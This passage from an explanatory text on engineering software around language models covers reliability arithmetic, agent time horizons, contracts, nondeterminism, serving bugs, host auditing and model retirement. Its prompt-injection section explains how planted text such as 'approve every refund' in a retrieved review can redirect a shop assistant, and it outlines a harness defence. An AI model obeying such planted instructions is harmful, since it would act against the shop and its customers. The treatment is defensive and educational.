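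To test this, they built small artificial worlds in which the true probability can be calculated. In one, a population has four groups of 67, 85, 9 and 79 members. The probabilities of the observed evidence in the four groups are 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2. Multiplying each group's size by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, for a total of 158.5. The event in question covers the first two groups, so its probability given the evidence is (33.5 + 76.5)/158.5, or about 0.694.

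Jev has one interface for yes-or-no events and another for choosing among options. For this event, the first returned a probability of 0.84 and the second returned 0.97, both valid values. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and referring the case to a person carries a loss of 0.10. The program should then answer only if the probability is at least 0.90. It therefore refers the case if it uses the first value, for a loss of 0.10, but answers "yes" if it uses the second, for an expected loss of about 0.306.

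Jev's two interfaces led to different actions in 32.8% of cases across 1,000 worlds, so the example was not a rare case. None of the four model setups Chen and Li tested met their passing standard.

A developer can check these relations on live requests without knowing the right answer, which makes them useful as an alarm. Agreement proves much less. If two reports are *p* and *p′* and the true probability is *q*, their average error is at least half the gap between them:

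(|*p* − *q*| + |*p′* − *q*|) / 2 ≥ |*p* − *p′*| / 2

In the example, half the gap is 0.065, but the average error is about 0.211, because both reports are too high. Across the four setups, the gap accounted for only 11% to 52% of the average error.

Averaging the two reports does not reliably help either. Here it gives 0.905, just above the threshold, so the program would still answer. It is safer to answer only when both reports lead to the same action. For Jev, this rule brought the average loss to 0.0965, barely below the 0.10 from referring every case to a person. Chen and Li tested one hosted service and three small models in worlds with only four groups, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary business questions, but the relations apply to any model that reports probabilities.

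### Instructions and data in one channel

So far we have assumed that inputs are not malicious. Database programmers have long known that if a program pastes a customer's text into an SQL query, the text may contain commands, and the database will run them. The standard fix is to send the query and the text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data.

A language model's API keeps the developer's instructions, the user's question and the results from tools in separate messages, but the software hosting the model joins them into a single sequence of tokens before the model processes them. The markers between messages are tokens too, so whether the model obeys a particular sentence depends on what it learned in training. If a shop's assistant retrieves a product review containing the words "approve every refund", the model may treat them as an instruction. Planting such text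 to manipulate a model is called prompt injection.

Prompt injection makes it impossible to write a full precondition for a model's input. Meyer's courier can weigh a package before accepting it, but no program can reliably tell whether a text contains something that a model will obey, because any sentence might have that effect in some context. The *Model Spec* lists malicious instructions hidden in a website as a risk, and gives tool results and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. This approach relies on training to restore the boundary between instructions and data. It should make attacks less likely to succeed, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

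A designer can put a firmer boundary in the harness. One model, with no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and fills in a record whose fields can hold only a date, a number or an item from a fixed list. Ordinary code checks the record and passes it to a second model, which chooses the actions and never receives the original text. Constrained decoding is valuable here because it keeps an instruction such as "approve every refund" out of a date field, though a free-text field would still let it through.

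This design is less flexible, because the second model cannot respond to anything the designer did not provide a field for. The hidden text can still cause the first model to write a false value. If a forged receipt leads it to record the wrong delivery date, the shop may refund a kettle long after the deadline, unless the harness takes the date from the shop's own order database.

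## What happens when several models and programs are combined

Models combine less predictably than good software components, so a developer cannot always work out how a system will behave from the interfaces of its parts. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines an example of this, an image-captioning system from before foundation models, one part at a time.

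### A captioning system made of three models

The system runs three models in sequence. A detector lists words that may describe a photograph, each with a score. A sentence generator turns the words into 500 likely captions, without access to the photograph. A ranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender in it. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, the generator had written an odd sentence around the word, and the ranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. A better result from any of the three might have prevented the mistake, so it makes little sense to attribute it to one of them. A contract like Meyer's would identify the faulty component, but nobody had specified which outputs were correct.

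Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed "computer", and the caption described a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer. When the researchers corrected the list of words, the caption got worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. The generator had learned from ordinary captions, where a bear in glasses is unlikely, so it added a person.

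To find out which part of the system was most worth improving, Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct each model's output. The workers added or removed words, deleted bad sentences, or chose the best of the ranker's top ten captions. The researchers then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and other workers judged the captions for 1,000 photographs.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
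|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Sentence generator | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Correcting the activities didn't help, partly because the generator couldn't always form a sensible sentence from the right words. For example, it wrote "A woman holding an office". The drops of about one percentage point could be due to chance, since each represents only 7 to 11 photographs.

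Most corrections helped on average. The gains from correcting each of the three models separately add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting all three together. But the designers could not have predicted these gains from the quality of each model alone. The same method would work for the online shop's assistant: staff could pick the right policy passages by hand for a few hundred questions and see how many answers improve. If few do, better retrieval is not worth paying for.

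Kästner and colleagues use a tax program for comparison, in which every part must be right for every valid input. Correcting one part of such a program should never make the whole less correct, although it may expose a bug elsewhere that the old error had hidden. A learned model works best on inputs like those it was trained on, which may include the usual mistakes of the model before it, so correcting the earlier model may make the later one less accurate. Lu and colleagues list easy replacement as an advantage of a chain of models. Connecting a new model is easy, but it changes the inputs to the models after it.

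### Feature interactions in ordinary software

Ordinary components can also combine badly. In the early 1990s, telephone companies added so many features that developers could no longer foresee how the features would affect each other. For example, call forwarding and call waiting each respond sensibly to a call on a busy line, but their responses conflict. Engineers call it a feature interaction when parts that work separately behave unexpectedly together.

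Kästner and colleagues give another example from the blogging software WordPress. One plug-in looks for the tag "[:weather:]" in a post, and another turns the characters ":]" into a smiling face. If the smiley plug-in runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. Either developer could have prevented this if they had known about the other plug-in, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of plug-ins. The problem is worse when programs act on the physical world. In a smart home, a heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window all change the room's temperature, and their combined effect depends on the layout of the house.

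Engineers limit where parts can affect each other and decide in advance what happens when they conflict. Android keeps apps away from each other's files and lets the user choose when several apps could open the same video. In a self-driving car, several programs may each calculate a target speed, and the car can use the lowest. The shop could use a similar rule and refer a refund request to staff whenever the model's interpretation of the policy conflicts with a date check in ordinary code.

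Such a rule works only if the designer knows which outcome is safe. The captioning system's ranker also resolves conflicts between the other two models, but it learned how from examples. It might learn to rank captions lower when they mention a person, and nobody could be sure when it would do so. Kästner and colleagues also recommend tests that a part should pass whatever other parts are installed. The shop could test that its assistant always keeps the customer's order number, whichever model summarises the conversation.

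### The arithmetic of chains

If a task has *n* independent steps that each succeed with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and about 90% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

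A verifier can improve these figures. Suppose it catches a share *c* of the errors, never rejects a correct result, and allows one retry. A step now succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the verifier catches it and the retry is right:

*p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*

The table applies this to steps that succeed 95% of the time. Its last two rows change the assumptions about retries.

| Verifier | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
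|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 0.60 |
| Catches 30% of errors | 0.964 | 0.69 |
| Catches 80% of errors | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| Catches 80%, unlimited retries | 0.990 | 0.90 |
| Catches 80%, one retry that works half the time | 0.970 | 0.74 |

Extra retries add little because most of the remaining failures are errors that the verifier missed. False alarms also lower the success rate, since the retry may replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the verifier in the third row also rejected 10% of correct results, success over ten steps would fall from 0.89 to 0.84.

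The last row is probably closer to real systems than the third. A model that has misread a policy once is likely to misread it again, and a verifier built on the same model may miss the error for the same reason. Some evidence of this comes from METR, which tests AI agents by running them several times on each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of these sets. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in only about 60% of sets.

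Dependence between the steps of one task can instead raise the overall success rate above *p*ⁿ. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.99 per step, and half are hard, with 0.91. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that all ten steps succeed is 0.65 instead of 0.60, because the failures are concentrated in the hard tasks. An agent that notices and repairs earlier mistakes will also do better than *p*ⁿ. It will do worse if an early mistake causes errors in later steps, or if the length of the task makes every step harder.

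### How agents' success falls with task length

METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the human working time of tasks that the agent completes with a given probability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human work fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. This is the chain formula with minutes in place of steps. If the failure rate is constant, the agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. For example, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

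The best model in that data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15 minutes. Later analyses of newer models found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Zhao reports that by 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

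Zhao proves that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion by itself. For example, the easy and hard tasks above succeed in 0.48 of cases on average over 20 steps, while squaring the ten-step figure of 0.65 gives only 0.42. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to decline with length because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures.

Zhao gave two open-weight reasoning models two versions of the same problems, one with twice as many steps as the other, and compared their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, average accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version. Longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may differ in real products. Still, a success rate measured on a step by itself may be too high to use in the chain formula when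 that step is part of a long task.

These curves are least informative about the high reliability that many products need. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for its fitted curve. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve, the horizon for success probability *p* is

*h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *β* is about 1, so the formula gives a 99% horizon of 59/99 minutes, or 36 seconds. Ord's constant rate gives about 51 seconds, but both figures are calculated, not measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated", so METR also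 needs longer tasks to measure stronger agents.

### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

A probabilistic assume-guarantee contract adds a probability to Meyer's idea. It consists of an assumption *A* about a part's inputs and surroundings, a guarantee *G* about what the part then does, and a lower bound on how often the contract holds. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) defines a run of the system as satisfying the contract if *G* is true whenever *A* is. A test might then establish, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 95% of runs satisfy it.

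A run in which the assumption is false counts as satisfying the contract. If only one request in ten meets the assumption and the part fails on half of those, the contract still holds in 95% of runs. A developer should therefore also check how often the part succeeds when its assumption is true.

Two contracts form a chain if the guarantee of one part ensures the assumption of the next. If they hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both hold with probability of at least

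*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

Suppose the shop's retrieval contract holds in 98% of runs and its answering contract in 97%. Both then hold in at least 95% of runs, because in the worst case the failures never overlap and their probabilities add up to 5%. This rule doesn't require the failures to be independent, but its result is cautious. For ten parts that each hold in 95% of runs, it guarantees only 50%, compared with 60% from the chain formula.

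All these probabilities depend on the mix of inputs. Vin and colleagues require developers to describe that mix in a program that generates random situations, such as varying weather and traffic. A shop could sample past customer questions, but the mix would change after Christmas, and an attacker would deliberately choose unusual questions.

In a chain, each part also affects the inputs of the next. If a team replaces the captioning system's detector, the sentence generator receives different words, and its old success rate may no longer apply. Vin and colleagues want to spare developers from retesting unchanged parts. Skipping the retest is safe for a part with a mathematical proof, which covers every input, but not for one whose success rate was measured with the old detector.

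Their main example is a simulated emergency braking system that estimates the distance to the car ahead by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model. The manufacturers guarantee the radar and laser under certain conditions. When both are accurate, the median must be accurate too, whatever the camera's reading. A proof therefore covered the 35% of situations that met these conditions, and the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could guarantee that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when they tested the system as a whole for the same time.

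The improvement depends on the sensor guarantees, which Vin and colleagues assumed, and the result applies only to the simulation. A product developer rarely has a similar guarantee for a language model. The design is still a useful example. The camera's model has no guarantee either, but the system is safe in good conditions because two more dependable parts can outvote it.

### Whether agents need three layers of contracts

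In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that safe agents need at least three layers of such contracts. In their example, a care-home robot's language model plans visits to three rooms to check whether the residents need water. A user layer checks the plan against the instructions and the home's rules before the robot observes anything. An operational layer checks whether the robot may act in its current surroundings, and blocks the visit to one room because of a clinical procedure there. A functional layer limits speed and force while the robot moves.

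The state of the corridor is unknown when the plan is made, and the robot's exact path doesn't exist until it moves. Bensalem and colleagues therefore argue that with fewer than three stages, at least one check would come too late or rest on a guess. Their argument is persuasive for robots, which can't undo a collision.

The proof is weaker than the title suggests. If a single program made the three checks one after another, Bensalem and colleagues would count it as three layers with hidden boundaries, so no working design could be a counterexample. The proof supports making three checks at three different times. The case for separate layers then depends on how much easier they are to inspect, which is a good engineering reason to use them but doesn't prove they are necessary.

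The three stages also fit many software agents poorly. The shop's agent has to look up the order before anyone can approve a refund for a kettle, because eligibility depends on the delivery date. The agent also has no speed or force to control. It needs checks on identity, policy and payment, but the argument gives no reason why these must form the same three layers.

The paper's illustrative estimates give the robot's three layers success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Under the cautious rule for combining contracts, the probability that all three succeed is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. Multiplying the probabilities that each layer succeeds given that the earlier ones did produces a higher figure, 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. This calculation is valid for any three events, so it doesn't favour a particular architecture.

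Another of the paper's formulas, meant to give a lower bound on safety, is wrong. It adds to 0.77 the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, but doesn't subtract the probability that all three fail together, so its result is sometimes too high and never too low. In the paper's example it gives 0.830, while the exact value from the same figures is 0.826. The error is larger when one language model serves several layers and can make them all fail at once, which is when a designer most needs a reliable bound. The estimates also contradict each other, since 0.826 and 0.857 are both supposed to be the exact probability for the same robot.

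Bensalem and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge several gaps. The steps of an agent's run depend on each other, so standard statistical methods don't apply directly. Developers would also have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever the model changed. The layers are a sensible design for robots, but the paper doesn't establish that agents in general require them.

### What formal models of agents have caught

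Some faults in an agent can be found before it runs. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small formal language for agents and describes a program that translates their configuration files into it. These files list the model, the prompt, the tools and often a maximum number of steps. Liu proved that an agent limited to *n* steps stops after at most *n*, provided every call to a model or tool finishes. If each step makes one model call costing a cent, a limit of 20 steps means those calls cost at most 20 cents.

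Liu's checker uses the same language to find defects such as an empty prompt, a limit of zero steps or a loop with no way to stop. It reported errors in 786 of 835 configurations from GitHub, or 94.1%. That figure overstates the number of broken agents, because 23 of the 50 errors Liu inspected by hand were false alarms. In those cases, the missing setting was in the project's Python code or elsewhere. When the checker also read the Python code, 96% of the errors it still reported in that sample were real.

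The checker found 483 configurations without a tool for ending the agent's work. In 300 of them, the surrounding framework's own code ends it, and another 95 had a limit on the number of steps. The other 88, about a tenth of all the configurations checked, had neither, so those agents might run indefinitely. A developer could fix most of these cases by adding a step limit.

These checks cover how the parts connect, not what they produce. In Liu's language, every model call takes text as input and outputs text, so an assistant passes the checks even if it quotes the wrong returns policy.

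*Graphical-Probabilistic Modeling of Generative Flows in LLM-Native Software Systems* (Braberman and Bonomo-Braberman, 2026) proposes diagrams that can also describe the quality of results. Each node is a piece of data, such as a summary or an answer, and arrows show which earlier data it depends on. Because a model's output varies, each node has a probability distribution. The notation is for documenting designs, not for checking them automatically. The paper's examples are hypothetical, so the notation has not yet revealed faults in real configurations.

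One of its uses is to compare a single model call with a chain. Suppose a model has to write an input that makes a program run a particular line of code. It can do so directly, or first describe suitable inputs and then write one. The designer can require that, in at least 95% of cases, the chain succeeds if the single call does. But if the single call succeeds in only 5% of cases, a chain that always fails would still pass, because every case where the single call fails counts as meeting the requirement. Braberman and Bonomo-Braberman therefore also define a measure of how often the chain succeeds where the single call fails. A developer can estimate both numbers by running the two designs on the same test cases.

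## Why the same request can get different answers

The same request can get different answers for four reasons, even when the model's weights stay fixed. The host's software may choose words at random by design, rounding errors may vary with the load on the server, the serving software may have faults, and hosts may run the same model with different software and settings. So although every copy of the weights file is identical, a model in use may not meet Szyperski's requirement that nobody can tell one copy of a component from another.

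### Sampling and temperature

The serving software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which engineers call sampling. It calculates these probabilities from scores that the model gives to the tokens. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the shop's assistant can begin its answer about the kettle with "Yes", which has a score of 2, or "No", which has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of 73%, so about one in four customers asking the same question would get "No". The probability of "Yes" rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at a temperature of 2.

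The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so at that setting serving software takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding suits a question about refunds, but a shop that wants ten different descriptions of a kettle needs some randomness. It can also make some reasoning models repeat themselves, as Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) note in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. A common compromise is top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and draws only from those.

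### Rounding errors and server load

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same request should get the same reply every time, but replies from hosted models still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding a second 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, so a different order can slightly change the scores.

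The software that runs language models almost never adds numbers in the order they arrive, although many engineers believed that the order of addition varied because thousands of processing cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a graphics chip can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result.

A server processes requests together in batches, whose size depends on how many other customers are using the server at that moment. Each core can add up a whole list by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each list among several cores and then combines the partial sums. The size of the batch therefore affects the order of addition. An identical batch would give an identical result, but a customer can't see or control which other requests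 are in it.

Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The two continuations probably had almost equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference could determine which one the model produced. After that, the replies were continuing from different text, and the differences grew.

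The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the chip, to make them "batch-invariant" in this way. All 1,000 replies were then identical, but the new kernels were slower. A test with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after some improvement, still about 60% longer than with the standard software.

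The developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, soon reduced this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34%, though on different workloads. SGLang also lets the caller supply a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so even sampled replies can be repeated. At its release, the deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

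A model can give repeatable answers if its operator accepts slower replies and keeps the chips and software the same. Developers who run an open-weight model can make that choice themselves, while customers of a hosted model have to rely on the host to make it.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in its serving systems.

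The earliest problem began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made it far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The routing was "sticky", so if one of a user's messages went to the wrong server, the next probably would too. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service, which offered the same model, the peak was only 0.18% of requests.

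From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips caused models to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The hardest fault to find was in the step that selects the most probable tokens before sampling. To save time, the software used an approximate method that might make mistakes among the least probable tokens. With certain batch sizes, it could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 hid this bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed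 it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests. The company switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic released its first fixes between 2 and 4 September, about four weeks after the first fault appeared. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users had trouble. The symptoms also differed between models and types of chip, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Nobody at first connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with the load change that day. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it isolate the bugs. It has since promised more sensitive tests that run continuously on live systems.

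According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Mike Hearn, an outside programmer, found the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code) most interesting. He has a point, because the selection step is ordinary code with a clear specification, which is to return the most probable tokens. A test could have compared the approximate method with an exact one, but it would have had to cover the right batch sizes, and it might still have missed a bug that disappears under debugging.

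The episode also shows that an unchanged model file does not guarantee unchanged answers. In April 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton responded to complaints about Claude 3 by saying that every server loaded the same file and ran "exactly the same software" (recorded in Willison, 2024). By 2025, Anthropic was running Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each type needed its own optimisations. The weights may well have been identical on all of them, but the answers customers receive also depend on the serving software.

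### The same weights on different hosts

Anyone can host an open-weight model and choose the software that serves it. To measure how much that choice matters, Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models on five serving programs and a reference program. They used greedy decoding, the same chip and one request at a time, so neither sampling nor batch size could explain the differences.

The largest gap was in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, on a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 78.5% of them with the reference program but only 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Much of the gap came from hidden default settings. Ollama penalised words the model had already used, which harms calculations that have to repeat the same numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added a special marker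 to the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points in a separate test.

A developer can correct such settings once they are known. Smaller differences remain because each program does its arithmetic differently. For example, turning off one time-saving technique in Ollama raised the same model's score on a test of graduate-level science by 3.5 points, which is only seven of the 198 questions. These numerical effects raised some scores and lowered others, and no program was best for every model.

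Such differences can also affect safety. The share of harmful prompts that got past the DeepSeek model's safeguards varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. A product developer who tests a model with one host and then moves to a cheaper host should repeat the tests, even if the model's name is the same.

### How an outsider can test a host

A host might also save money by serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or a quantized version, whose weights it has rounded to fewer digits. Users can't detect this by running the open weights locally with greedy decoding and comparing the replies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this with two models and 100 prompts in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, and the hosts' replies never matched the local ones exactly.

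Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the whole spread of replies instead. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and counts the positions at which two replies have the same character or token. Let *S*(*r*, *r*) be the average number of matches between two reference replies, *S*(*h*, *h*) the average between two of the host's replies, and *S*(*r*, *h*) the average between one of each. The distance between the two sources is

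*D* = *S*(*r*, *r*) + *S*(*h*, *h*) − 2*S*(*r*, *h*)

If replies from the same source match in 12 positions on average, but replies from different sources match in only 9, *D* is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources run the same model, *D* should be close to zero. To find out whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two random groups and count how often *D* is at least 6.

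With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test typically detected 77.4% of altered models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (each a single model at a single host) for four of Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all of Azure's and Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

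A host can fail a test without cheating or giving worse answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied Gao and colleagues' method to one host, and the method flagged the host every time. The host had only left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position.

Zhu and colleagues' own method needs only one reply per prompt from the host. The auditor gets 100 replies from the trusted copy, scores all 101 by how unlikely their words are under that copy, and notes where the host's reply ranks. Over many prompts, an honest host's ranks should be spread evenly. This method was better than the older test at detecting a model with weights rounded to 4 bits. For one Gemma model, it caught the switch 39% of the time, compared with 21% for the older test, averaged over hosts that secretly switched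 anywhere from none to all of their requests. Neither method worked for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

A dishonest host can also avoid detection by swapping the model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of replies came from a quantized model, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the host about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. But honest hosts use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, so a strict test would wrongly flag many of them.

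*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its method first finds the temperature that best fits all the host's replies together, since an honest setting tends to shift them all. It then counts the replies that are still very unlikely and compares that count with what honest settings can produce. With 200 requests, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. When a host sent 10% of requests to a different model, it detected the switching at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The two earlier tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, detected none of the switches in the settings where they were compared. But when replies were long, API-TAIL almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same Qwen model from its developer's own platform.

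All these methods need a trusted copy of the weights, so they don't work for closed models such as Claude. An outsider can still test whether a closed model's behaviour has changed over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. The temperature formula shows why such prompts are sensitive to small changes. If two tokens are exactly tied and an update raises one score by 0.02, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.5% at a temperature of 1, but to 88% at a temperature of 0.01. The method cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that needs only text, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints. It doesn't show whether a change comes from a new model, a new setting or a fault.

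A host can prove which software and weights it is using by running the model inside a protected area of the chip that certifies them. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by less than 3% when a server handled 64 requests at once. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the host has to agree to the arrangement.

### Repeatable wrong answers

Repeatable answers can still be wrong. In Pape and colleagues' tests, the DeepSeek model on Ollama got the same score in all twelve runs, failing about 500 of the 1,319 mathematics problems each time.

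Greedy decoding can even make wrong answers more common and harder to detect. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle has missed the deadline, so the right answer is "No", and the model gives that answer a probability of 27%. With a temperature of 1, about a quarter of such customers would get the right answer. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, none would, and an engineer who checked the assistant by asking twice would get the same wrong answer both times. Asking repeatedly at a temperature of 1 would at least have shown that the model was uncertain.

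Repeatability also covers only requests that match character for character. A customer who writes "broken" instead of "cracked" has sent a different prompt and may get a different answer. Repeatability does help with debugging. If the shop has logged the full prompt and settings, an engineer can reproduce a wrong answer, then change one thing at a time to find the cause.

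## Updates and retirements of a model in use

A provider can replace a hosted model as well as change the software that serves it. Each request includes the name of a model, and the provider decides what that name refers to. A snapshot is one fixed version, often with its release date in the name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name that the provider can move from one version to another. According to Google's changelog, the alias gemini-flash-latest moved to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Every program that used the alias got a new model on those dates without any change to its code.

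### Notice periods and retirement

Snapshots don't last forever either. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to make room for new ones. OpenAI and Google also retire models, but the three companies differ in how much notice they give and what happens after a model is retired.

| Provider | Notice | Later requests | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 months for specialised ones; perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Fail | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
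| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| Google (Gemini API) | In 2026, anything from the same day to more than three months | Some go to a newer model, others fail | Gemini 3.7 Flash: notice on 8 October 2026, requests routed to Gemini 3.8 Flash from the same day |

OpenAI allows itself to retire a model with less notice than usual for safety or compliance reasons. According to the dates in its list, developers who use GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through the API got only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the list gives no reason. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it runs, so Amazon Bedrock may retire the same model on a different day. If a government orders a provider to withdraw a model, the provider's notice period does not protect developers.

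Rerouting keeps a product running, but even a specific version name can then lead to a different model. If the shop's assistant requested gemini-3.7-flash on 7 October and again on 9 October, it got two different models. This fails the test of stable versions, and the change is harder to notice than a failed request.

Providers also retire models quickly. Lampson thought outside clients need a component to stay compatible for years, but Claude Opus 4.1 lasted one year, and Google rerouted requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after its release. Even the recommended replacement can change during the notice period. A reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November 2026 OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol.

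### Why no version number means "compatible"

Many software libraries use semantic versioning, a convention that gives each release three numbers. Version 2.4.1 becomes 2.4.2 after a bug fix, 2.5.0 after an addition that existing programs can ignore, and 3.0.0 after a change that may break them. A developer can usually install 2.5.0 after a quick check, but should expect to rewrite some code for 3.0.0.

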